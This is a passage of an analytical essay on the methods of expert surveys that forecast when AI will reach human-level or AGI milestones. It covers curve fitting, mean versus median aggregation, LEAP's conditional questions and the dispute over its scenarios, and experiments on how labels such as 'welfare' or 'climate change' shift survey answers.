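F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

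Here θ is a number of years that stretches or compresses the curve, k determines its shape, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. For each respondent, a computer looks for the k and θ that minimise the sum of the squared errors,

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's probabilities and t₁, t₂ and t₃ the years that go with them.

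A respondent who gave the three median answers from 2023 would say 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The best fit to these answers has k of about 1.6 and θ of about 15.5 years. This curve gives 9.4% at 5 years, 50.3% at 20 and 89.5% at 50, so it misses each answer by less than one percentage point.

The gamma curve fits some people's answers less well, because it has only two adjustable numbers and so can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found from the individual fits that when the curve can't match all three answers, it tends to match two closely and miss the 10% or the 90% one. For example, one respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implies 99.98%.

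The cause is the use of squared errors, which count a miss of five percentage points the same whether the respondent said 50% or 99%. Near 50%, such a miss hardly changes the meaning of a forecast, but near 99% it can turn near-certainty into real doubt. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead:

L = −Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

Log loss heavily penalises a curve that gives a probability near 0 or 1 where the respondent gave a less extreme one. On his informal reading, minimising squared error fits more than 15% of the responses extremely poorly, but most of the other fits are close to those from log loss.

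### Beyond the last answered year

The respondent above, whose answers the curve fits well, said nothing about what happens after 50 years, but the curve gives HLMI a 98% chance within 80 years and 99.4% within 100. The respondent might agree, or might think there is a 10% chance that nobody will ever build HLMI. A gamma curve can't represent the second opinion because it always rises to 100% eventually.

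Extrapolation matters more for people who gave low probabilities. For example, the table shows three standard types of curve that fit the median fixed-years answers for FAOL in 2023 (0%, 2% and 10%) about equally well.

| Type of curve | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.6% | 2% | 10% | 142 |
| Gamma | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 158 |
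| Log-normal | 0.4% | 2% | 10% | 229 |

The 50% year is 2165, 2181 or 2252 depending on the type of curve, and nothing in the three answers favours one over another. The respondent has said only that the year when FAOL becomes more likely than not is over 50 years away.

Adamczewski notes that previous analysts never justified the gamma distribution, and he knows of no strong argument for any other standard type. He therefore used "flexible" distributions of his own, which pass exactly through all three points. His method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can reproduce his results.

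Adamczewski tried the Weibull distribution, a generalised gamma and his own curves, with different measures of error, and none of them dramatically changed the combined forecast. He suggests this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but admits he doesn't fully understand why such clear problems in individual fits have so little effect overall. The gamma distribution is therefore unlikely to be responsible for the 2047 headline. His result gives less reason to trust the distant part of the FAOL curve, where every method has to extrapolate from the same few answers.

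### Averaging the curves

The final step combines hundreds of curves into one. AI Impacts takes the mean probability for each calendar year, but it could take the median instead. Suppose an optimist gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2045, a moderate 40% and a sceptic 5%. The mean is 45% and the median is 40%. The table adds other years for the same three people.

| By the year | Optimist | Moderate | Sceptic | Mean | Median |
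|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 60% | 15% | 1% | 25% | 15% |
| 2045 | 90% | 40% | 5% | 45% | 40% |
| 2050 | 95% | 48% | 8% | 50% | 48% |
| 2055 | 97% | 55% | 11% | 54% | 55% |
| 2075 | 99% | 80% | 20% | 66% | 80% |
| 2125 | 100% | 97% | 43% | 80% | 97% |

The mean curve reaches 50% in 2050 and the median curve in about 2051, so the headline year is nearly the same. But the mean curve doesn't reach 80% until 2125, while the median curve does in 2075. The mean curve is more spread out because the optimist raises it in the early years and the sceptic lowers it in the later ones.

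If the sceptic decides that HLMI will never arrive, the mean's 50% year moves to about 2054 and the mean can never rise above 67%, but the median doesn't change. If the moderate instead brings all their dates forward by ten years, the median's 50% year moves ten years earlier, to 2041, while the mean's moves only five, to 2045. The median is unaffected by how extreme the outlying opinions are, but it depends heavily on whoever is in the middle.

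Another option is to average the years in which the curves reach a given probability. The mean is useless because a few enormous answers dominate it. In 2023, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years. About 387 people answered in that format, so three answers of "never", each recorded as 100 million years, would be enough to produce that mean.

The median gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities for each year or over years for each probability. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem but had no proof. It can be proved for an odd number of respondents whose curves always rise. The median probability by 2050 is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the respondents give at least 50% by 2050. Those are the same people whose 50% years are 2050 or earlier, so the median 50% year is also 2050 or earlier. The same argument works for any other year and probability.

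The geometric mean of odds is a more sophisticated option that gives more weight to extreme probabilities. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% and 10%, and 0.1% and 10%. Their ordinary means are nearly the same, 5.5% and 5.05%, although the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair. Their geometric means of odds correspond to probabilities of 3.2% and 1.0%. For the optimist, moderate and sceptic in 2045, the method gives 41%, close to the median.

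The geometric mean of odds fails when anyone gives 0% or 100%, as many ESPAI respondents do, because a single 0% makes the result 0%. Analysts can replace extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends on the replacement values. Adamczewski found that raising every probability below 10% to about 10%, and lowering every one above 90% to about 90%, makes the geometric mean of odds give roughly the same curve as the ordinary mean. He considers this adjustment too drastic for a survey that explicitly asks for the years when the probability reaches 10% and 90%. But if respondents who answer 0% are mostly overconfident, the ordinary mean has the advantage of discounting their answers.

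### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski made four changes to the analysis of the 2023 answers. He used flexible curves instead of gamma curves, took the median instead of the mean, combined the HLMI and FAOL questions, and showed how widely individual forecasts vary. The table compares his results with those he got using the original method.

| Analysis | Milestone | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
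|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method | FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski | HLMI and FAOL combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of a single 50% year: surveyed experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but likely (80%) by 2103. This presentation is better because readers can see that the forecast is a range, but the two dates themselves are harder to accept.

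The combined 80% year, 2103, is earlier than the original 80% year for either question (2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL). Averaging the two forecasts can't produce this, so the change must come mainly from the switch to the median. By 2110, the original method gives an 80% chance of HLMI and a 50% chance of FAOL, so an equally weighted mean would be about 65%. The early date changes too. By 2047, the original method gives 50% for HLMI and a little under 20% for FAOL, which average roughly 34%, whereas his curve gives 20% by 2048.

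Both of the dates Adamczewski recommends quoting therefore depend on the median. He has "very low" confidence that it is better than the mean, but chose it because it gives the same answer whether he combines years or probabilities. He has moderate confidence in combining the two questions, high confidence in the flexible curves, and very high confidence in showing the range of responses.

That last change is the most useful. By 2048, the middle half of the forecasts runs from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of experts give automation less than a 1% chance by then and another quarter give it more than 60%. By 2103, the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. Earlier graphs showed a few dozen randomly chosen curves and a narrow band around the average. The band shows only how precisely the survey measures the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. The band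 became narrower in 2023 because the sample was larger, while individual forecasts remained as scattered as before.

Some of this spread comes from how the survey asked its questions rather than from disagreement between people. Each respondent answered one of two questions in one of two formats, and both the question and the format move the dates by many years. If every researcher held the same opinion but reacted to wording in the usual way, the combined forecasts would still be spread out. Adamczewski acknowledges this and says that purists might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. The near-certainty by 2103 may also be partly artificial, since that year is 80 years after the survey and the fixed-years questions went no further than 50 years.

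### Whether to pool the two questions

Adamczewski argues for combining HLMI and FAOL mainly because readers will remember one number whatever the survey team publishes. He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Seven gave a date for at least one of the milestones, six of them for HLMI only and one for both. If writers are going to choose one figure, he would prefer it to reflect both sets of answers.

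He also points out that AI Impacts already combines fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two, without publishing a separate headline for each. Anyone who objects to pooling answers that disagree should object to that too. But those two formats ask about the same milestone under the same conditions, so their answers should match. It is much less clear that answers about tasks and occupations should match. In the discussion of the forum post, the LEAP author calls the view that the two milestones are equivalent "reasonably disputed".

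Only the HLMI question assumes no major disruption to science, so a combined date is only partly conditional, and it is unclear exactly what it forecasts. The date may also mix ability with adoption, since some respondents may have misread the FAOL question the same way *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* did.

More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. Each FAOL answer therefore counts about 2.2 times. Without the resampling, HLMI would have 69% of the weight and the combined date would be earlier. Equal weights are a natural choice for two measurements of the same thing, but there is no evidence that the two questions are equally good measurements.

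The weights matter more when the combined answer is a median than when it is a mean. If every HLMI respondent gave a 60% chance by some year and every FAOL respondent gave 10%, the median would be 60% with 51% of the weight on HLMI and 10% with 49%. The mean would stay close to 35%. Real answers to the two questions overlap, so the actual effect is much smaller, but the combined median still falls among the more optimistic FAOL answers and the more pessimistic HLMI answers. The resulting year, 2073, is a compromise between two questions, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the year by which the typical researcher expects either milestone.

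## Conditions and rules for deciding that the milestone has arrived

Along with a definition, survey teams tell respondents what to assume, such as that no catastrophe interrupts research. Some also give a resolution rule for deciding whether the milestone has arrived. Both are part of what respondents forecast, so a writer who reports the forecast year and the full definition can still mislead readers by leaving out the assumptions or the rule.

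### Assuming that science continues

ESPAI's 50% year for HLMI, 2042 in the latest wave, assumes no major negative disruption to science. Removing that condition requires the chance of a disruption, which ESPAI doesn't ask for. In the simplest case, a disruption has probability d and would rule out HLMI for good, which gives

P(HLMI by year t) = (1 − d) × P(HLMI by year t, given no disruption)

If d is 10%, the published curve has to reach 55.6% (0.5 divided by 0.9) before the unconditional probability is 50%. In Adamczewski's run of the original method on the 2023 answers, the curve rose from 50% in 2047 to 80% in 2110. If it rose at a steady pace between those years, it would reach 55.6% in about 2059, twelve years after 2047. The real delay would be shorter, because the curve rises faster at first and most disruptions would only postpone HLMI.

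The 10% is only an illustration. The nearest published figure is also 10%, but Portfolio reports it as the median chance that respondents in 2024 gave to AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Such a catastrophe would probably follow HLMI rather than prevent it.

It is also unclear what counts as a disruption. Playtech.ro reports that in the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 39.2% of researchers wanted development of the most advanced AI to slow down and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. A researcher who expects governments to impose a halt could reasonably include it in an ESPAI forecast or leave it out, and one who favours a halt might not consider it "negative".

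### Assuming that the milestone arrives

LEAP's condition is much stronger because it is about the milestone itself. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then the year in which they expect this agreement if it happens. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047.

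The two parts combine as

P(agreement by year t) = P(agreement before 2100) × P(agreement by year t, given agreement before 2100)

For the median expert, this gives:

| By the year | If agreement comes before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional 50% year is the year in which the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. Because 62.5% is halfway between the published 50% and 75% points, a straight line between them gives 2057 or 2058. For superforecasters, the chance by 2047 is also 40%, and their unconditional 50% year would be about 2054 if their curve had the same shape as the experts'. Neither group has an unconditional 90% year before 2100.

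The difference is a modest seven years only because 80% is a high probability. If the median expert had given agreement a 45% chance, the conditional year could still have been 2050, but there would be no unconditional 50% year this century. The condition also makes late forecasts look earlier. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2026 to 2174 has an unconditional 50% year of 2100, but should answer 2063 if told to assume that it arrives before 2100. Answers to a question like LEAP's are therefore likely to be closer together than the panelists' opinions.

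### Why the two medians may not multiply

The calculation above treats the median expert as one person who gave both answers. Suppose instead that three panelists answer as follows:

| Panelist | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if agreement comes before 2100 | By 2050, without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

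The medians of the two answers are 80% and 50%, as in LEAP, but the median unconditional chance by 2050 is 28.5%, not 40%.

The product of the two medians equals the median of the panelists' own products if the panelists are in the same order on both questions, because the same person is then in the middle each time. This may be roughly true of LEAP, since people who think AGI likely this century also tend to expect it sooner. An important exception is anyone who thinks current methods will either succeed within twenty years or fail for good, and who should therefore give a low probability and an early year. The Institute could settle the matter by multiplying each panelist's two answers and publishing the median. Until then, 40% by 2050 and an unconditional year in the late 2050s are estimates.

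### Forecasting what judges will say

LEAP's question is also about a future opinion, the majority vote of its panel. A system might meet the Institute's definition of AGI for years before most panelists accept that it does, or they might accept a system that doesn't meet it. The definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and nobody is likely to test a system in all of them, so the panelists would have to rely partly on their impressions. The Institute plans to run LEAP until 2028, so anyone forecasting a vote in 2050 also has to guess who would be on the panel.

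If no one who is convinced later changes their mind, the Institute's initial panel of 339 experts reaches a majority when the 170th agrees, however long the others remain sceptical. If consensus means nine out of ten, the same panel wouldn't reach it until the 306th agreed, so a smaller group of sceptics could delay it. In the survey behind Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, 45% of respondents thought a "scientific consensus" by 2040 that AGI exists was likely, and 49% thought it was unlikely. Someone who is sure AGI will arrive in 2035 could answer "unlikely" because they expect scientists to go on arguing about it.

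In its 2022 tournament, the Institute instead made Nick Bostrom the only judge of whether the milestone had arrived. This avoids a vote, but the forecast then depends on one philosopher's standards. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave a 74.8% chance of arrival by 2100. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would turn 127 that year, so the forecast makes sense only if someone else could judge in his place.

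The judges may be hypothetical. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, describes a survey by the Institute on how much AI might speed up AI research. No single benchmark could compare models faithfully, so the survey relied on how a "theoretical" panel of experts would judge the models' relative economic value.

A forecast can be scored only if there is a way to decide whether the milestone has arrived, and broad definitions of AGI don't supply one. ESPAI has no resolution rule for HLMI, which keeps the question simple but leaves each respondent to decide what would count as proof. Metaculus instead uses a list of tests. These are easier to check, but a system might pass them all and still be unable to do most jobs.

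### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

The difference between forecasting an event and forecasting a judgment that it has happened caused a public dispute in November 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first three waves of the LEAP survey. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that does basic research tasks and writes mediocre fiction. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Like ESPAI's milestones, the scenarios described what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it.

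The paper stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. But the Institute had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the state of AI.

In the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard objected to the survey's scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought this was close to AGI, or AGI outright, and that calling it "slow" would anchor respondents to expect a lot of progress. The survey had no scenario in which AI stayed roughly as it was in 2025.

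One author replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, so a panelist who expected stagnation could predict votes for the slow scenario. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, but Bouchard later put its chance of happening by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand. If people who read the same description can disagree this much, a panel may well be split in 2030 over what has happened.

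Bouchard's objection is stronger for robots than for software. The Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, which supports the objection. LEAP's own panel has since given software forecasts that weaken it. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, although benchmark tasks may be easier than freelance jobs. The Institute could find out whether the word "slow" influenced anyone only by giving some panelists a different set of scenarios.

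### How a share of votes became a probability

The more technical criticism was that 23% is not a probability of rapid progress. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, identifies three different questions that the Institute had mixed up:

- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
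- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Panelists received the third question, but the paper's main text presented the results as answers to the first, and a footnote described the second.

The answers can differ a lot. In one of titotal's examples, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The panelist also thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really was rapid, and with 20% probability if it wasn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

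0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

So a panelist who believes 23% should answer 36%.

For the third question, suppose instead that the panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. The best answer now depends on the scoring. The Institute scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two results, again 36%. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the result in the more likely case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey, especially since the question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said publicly that he had misread the question.

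The published 23% can therefore reflect quite different beliefs about the probability of rapid progress. The original report of the result was accurate if panelists ignored the wording and simply gave that probability, or if they expected the panel to be unanimous and correct. If they expected one panelist in ten to misjudge the outcome either way, 23% implies a belief of about 16%. If they expected 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress and 20% to see it where there was none, as in the example, it implies a belief of only about 4%. The belief could also be higher than 23%. It would be about 33% if panelists expected only 60% of the panel to recognise rapid progress and 5% to see it where there was none.

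### The Institute's defence and correction

The Institute accepted early on that it should have included the words "best matching", but at first defended presenting the results as probabilities. It argued that the group's later judgement can stand in for an outcome that nobody can measure directly, which lets researchers reward accurate forecasts. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the paper, also argued that asking respondents to predict the panel's answers is useful when a respondent is stubborn, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict accurately what everyone else will say.

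titotal agreed that scoring is worthwhile but replied that one number can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. A panelist might answer 50% because rapid progress seems as likely as not, or because the panel seems likely to vote at random. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding questions about the panel that the Institute could score. This is a better design, because the direct answer would be available to readers and the others would still show who forecasts well.

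By early December 2025, the Institute had corrected its text to state that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario fits best. Karger maintained that the mistake had no large effect on the paper's findings, and this seems right for the claim that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Most plausible corrections lower the probability of rapid progress, which would strengthen that contrast. The mistake matters more to anyone who quotes 23% as the experts' chance of rapid progress by 2030.

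The 2026 AGI question avoids part of this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, not for the size of the vote. The answer is still a forecast of the panel's verdict, but the Institute's summary doesn't consistently describe it that way. The main text correctly describes the 80% as the chance that most panelists will agree, but the heading above it refers to experts expecting AGI before 2100, and a footnote describes the year as the first in which a suitable system exists.

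### "Never" answers

Some respondents think the milestone will never arrive. A median can in principle include these answers, because "never" is later than every year. Each one moves the median half a place later in the ordered list of answers. If more than half of the respondents answer "never", there is no median year.

Analysts often drop "never" answers, which makes the result conditional. Müller and Bostrom's 2040, for instance, is the median among people who named a year. For an aggregate curve, the effect follows the same arithmetic as LEAP's 80%. In the survey by Gruetzemacher's team, 15 of 164 respondents answered "never" for 99% of tasks. If the team had counted them as giving 0% for every year, the whole group's average would have reached 50% only when the curve for everyone else reached 55%.

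Surveys also differ in what "never" means. In the Cybernews survey, 3.9% of respondents thought that AGI is impossible to build, which is a stronger claim than expecting nobody to build it this century. LEAP's median expert gives a 20% chance that there will be no agreement before 2100 that AGI has arrived. This outcome is broader still, since it includes both AGI arriving in 2150 and AGI that most panelists refuse to recognise.

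### "Already here" answers

Respondents who think the milestone has already arrived pull a median earlier, and there are now enough of them to matter. The Cybernews survey is a small example, and Playtech.ro notes that it doesn't represent a consensus of researchers. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

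Of the 103 respondents, 23 answered that such a system exists, 25 expected it within two years, 20 expected it in three to five years, and four thought it impossible. The remaining 31 chose a later period or gave no estimate. The table counts all 31 as later and shows where the median respondent falls depending on which answers analysts leave out.

| Answers included | Respondents | Place of the middle respondent among the 20 who said three to five years |
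|---|---|---|
| All | 103 | 4th |
| All except "impossible" | 99 | 2nd |
| All except "already exists" | 80 | Between 15th and 16th |

The median stays in the same band each time, but leaving out "already exists" moves it most of the way from the early end of the band to the late end. Leaving out "impossible" has little effect because only four people chose it.

An "already exists" answer is mostly a judgement about present systems and what the definition means, so it can shift a median even if people's expectations of future AI stay the same. If 29 more of these researchers decided that existing systems meet the definition, the median answer would be that AGI already exists.

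Some respondents may also have meant these answers loosely. While 23 people said that AGI exists, only 20 (19.4%) said that current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three people who said AGI exists did not also say that current methods are enough. Fewer respondents (5.9%) thought that a more demanding milestone, superintelligence, already exists, meaning AI that considerably surpasses the best human experts in a wide range of fields.

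Respondents who think a milestone has already arrived affect some surveys more than others, depending on the resolution rule. LEAP's question is when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so a panelist who is convinced that it already does can't answer "now". That panelist has to estimate how long it will take to persuade the others, and the answer enters the median as a future year.

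## What survey experiments show about the effect of a label

If Müller and Bostrom were right to avoid existing terms, researchers may give different dates for the same definition depending on whether it is labelled "AGI" or "high-level machine intelligence". No published experiment seems to have tested this on AI experts. ESPAI's random split between HLMI and FAOL doesn't test it, because the definition and the preceding questions change along with the name. The closest evidence comes from split-ballot experiments on welfare and the climate, and from a few on names for AI systems. Nearly all of these experiments surveyed members of the public.

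### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since 1984 it has randomly given respondents different names for some of those problems. *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) reports the results for 1985. Of the 762 people asked about "assistance to the poor", 64.7% said the country spent too little, compared with 19.3% of the 719 asked about "welfare". Other polls going back to 1968 showed similar differences, with an average gap of 39 percentage points. The effect has lasted, and *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) reports a gap of 43.7 points for the two decades combined.

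Few wording effects are this large. In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, Rasinski examined the same experiments for 1984 to 1986, including four other problems whose names differed substantially between the two versions. The table shows how many people in 1986 thought the country spent too little.

| First name | Too little | Second name | Too little | Gap in points |
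|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance to the poor | 62.8% | Welfare | 23.1% | 39.7 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | 66.8% | Law enforcement | 52.9% | 13.9 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | 60.7% | Drug rehabilitation | 56.3% | 4.4 |

For the remaining two problems, defence and foreign aid, Rasinski found no effect that held in all three years. Changing the name can therefore have a large effect, a small one or none, and it would have been hard to guess which beforehand.

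The two labels in each of these pairs differ in meaning, though. "Welfare" refers to particular government programmes, while "assistance to the poor" could include jobs, schools or free medicine. Someone who thinks the programmes waste money can consistently want to spend less on welfare and more on the poor. The 40-point gap therefore combines the effect of the word with the effect of asking about different things, and the experiment can't separate them.

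Smith tried to find out what "welfare" brought to mind. Racial attitudes were about equally related to answers to both versions of the question, so an association with racial minorities can't explain why "welfare" is so much less popular than "assistance to the poor." Views on taxes did differ between the versions. In 1984, people who opposed more spending on "welfare" were more likely to think their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed more spending on "assistance to the poor" were less likely to think so. Smith concluded that "welfare" also makes people think of waste and bureaucracy. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the survey had no question about government waste, and the link between taxes and welfare disappeared in 1985.

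### "Global warming" and "climate change"

"Global warming" and "climate change" come closer to being two names for one thing. Scientists use the first for rising surface temperatures and the second for a wider set of changes, but most people and many pollsters use them interchangeably. *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) reports a spring 2009 survey that asked 2,267 American adults whether it was happening, using one term or the other. With "climate change", 74.0% leaned towards believing that it was, compared with 67.7% for "global warming". Nearly all of the difference came from Republicans, at 60.2% for "climate change" and 44.0% for "global warming". Democrats gave almost identical answers to both versions.

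The questions differed in more than their label, although the paper calls them "otherwise identical". People in the "global warming" group read that the world's temperature may have been "going up", while people in the other group read that it may have been "changing". It is easier to doubt that something has gone up than that it has changed, so this difference in wording may explain some of the effect. The label apparently explains some of it too, because Republicans' answers still differed by about nine points in a 2016 national survey that asked simply whether global warming or climate change "is really happening".

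Other replications have mostly found less:

- Gallup's 2014 environment poll found only modest differences between the two terms among both Democrats and Republicans.
- Soutter and Mottus (2020), in *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*, repeated the 2009 procedure with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and found no significant effect of wording on belief.
- *Shifting views on "global warming" and "climate change" in the United States* (2020) also found no effect on belief, but respondents attributed "climate change" more to natural causes than they did "global warming".

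The largest test changed more than the label in one of its four questions. *Global warming vs. climate change frames* (Stefkovics and Zenovitz, 2023) describes a telephone survey of about 30,000 people in 30 European countries. In the other three questions, the only difference between the groups was whether the term was "global warming" or "climate change". The term had no effect on how worried people were or on whether they blamed human activity, and at most a slight effect on how bad they expected the impact to be. Belief that the phenomenon exists was clearly higher in the "climate change" group, which the paper counts as a replication of the earlier result. However, that group was asked whether the world's climate was changing, while the other was asked whether the Earth's temperature had been increasing. Because the second version didn't include the words "global warming", the comparison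 can't show the effect of the label.

The later results may be weaker partly because the associations of words change over time. If so, any measured label effect applies to a particular period. "AGI" is probably more prone to such shifts than "climate change", since it has gone from a specialist term to a headline word within a few years. An experiment on AI labels in 2026 would be weak evidence of how researchers read the same labels in 2016.

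An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. Stefkovics and Zenovitz describe an earlier American experiment, by Villar and Krosnick, in which Republicans thought "climate change" was a more serious problem than "global warming" and Democrats thought the reverse. In a sample with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, the average could have shown no difference between the two terms.

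Familiarity may matter as well. *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra, 2024) found that people generally expressed less concern when they didn't know the term. The British Psychological Society quotes the team's conclusion that differences between terms in people's willingness to act were "small at best". The finding about unfamiliar terms is a reason to be careful with coined labels such as HLMI in AI surveys. A new term has no prior associations, but few respondents have met it before, and nobody knows how that affects the dates they give.

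### Names for AI systems

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on the words people use for software that makes or supports decisions. In the first, 397 people, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence", with no description of the system.

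The choice of term considerably affected people's impressions. They thought "artificial intelligence" was more complex than a "computer" or an "automated system", more humanlike than most of the other terms, and more capable than a "decision support system" or a "sophisticated statistical model". The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 18% of the variation in how capable it seemed.

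The same people then rated whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather, evaluating X-rays and diagnosing mental illness. This part of the study is the closest to a timeline survey, whose milestones also compare machines with people. The term used for the system had no significant effect on the ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings for the other nine terms were all within 0.14 points of the rating for "artificial intelligence", while ratings for different tasks differed by up to 1.8 points. The data are compatible with an effect of a quarter of a point, so the experiment rules out large label effects better than small ones.

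Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with humans may have removed the label's effect by leading people to treat every term as "not a human". Alternatively, concrete tasks may give people something better than the word to base their answers on. If the comparison with humans makes the word unimportant, labels should matter little for nearly all milestones in timeline surveys. If concrete tasks do, labels should matter less for a milestone like Metaculus's list of tests than for one like "every task", which leaves respondents to imagine the tasks.

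In the second experiment, 622 participants saw a description of a factory or call centre where either a human manager or a system assigned or evaluated an employee's work. The description used one of six terms for the system. Participants trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", even though the descriptions were otherwise the same. Of the six terms, "sophisticated statistical model" had the best ratings for trust and fairness when the system evaluated employees, but the worst when it assigned tasks.

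The second experiment partly repeated an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an algorithm that assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "robot" and "computer program" but not with the other four terms, including Lee's own "algorithm". They conclude that the choice of word could determine whether a study replicates. Their warning is fair, but with about 44 people for each combination of term and job, chance alone could easily make some comparisons significant and others not.

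A more recent experiment changed the description of AI rather than its name. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others described "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, including whether in 10 to 20 years it would be as good as human doctors at managing treatment. The team had 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

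The humanlike language had little or no effect on these views. A fifth group read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and their views changed substantially, so the experiment could detect a shift. The claims a text made about AI therefore affected views far more than its humanlike wording did. But participants in all groups read articles containing much other information, whereas a survey respondent may see only a label and two sentences of definition.

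### How a name could change a date

The experiments suggest several ways a label might affect a forecast. The simplest is that people associate the word with other things, as they apparently associate "welfare" with waste. "AGI" may remind one researcher of company announcements and another of decades of failed predictions. The first might give an earlier date than they would for HLMI and the second a later one, even though both understand the definition.

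People may also take two words to refer to different things. Rasinski argues that this explains most of the effects on spending questions, because even a small change of wording can change what the question means to a respondent. For their 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly gave each respondent one of four terms ("artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which technologies on a list used it. That experiment did not ask when any technology would arrive. In a timeline survey, a respondent might similarly think "AGI" means a single system that learns like a person, while "high-level machine intelligence" could be a collection of separate programs.

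A definition should prevent that kind of confusion, but only if respondents use it. Someone who has argued about AGI for years may see the familiar letters, skip the definition and answer the question they already had in mind. If a share s of respondents do this, the group's average probability for a given year is

average = (1 − s) × P(definition) + s × P(label)

where P(definition) is the average among people who use the survey's definition and P(label) the average among people who go by their own idea of the label. Suppose the first average is 35%, and the second is 50% for "AGI" but 40% for "high-level machine intelligence". If 30% of respondents ignore the definition, the survey will get 39.5% with one label and 36.5% with the other. The people who ignored the definition differ by ten points, but the survey results differ by only three.

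The same formula implies that if people go by the label, changing the definition under it has less effect than it should. If a survey team tightens its definition of AGI between waves, it might find that the predicted date hardly moves and conclude that researchers now expect faster progress, when some of them never noticed the change.

### Whether a definition solves the problem

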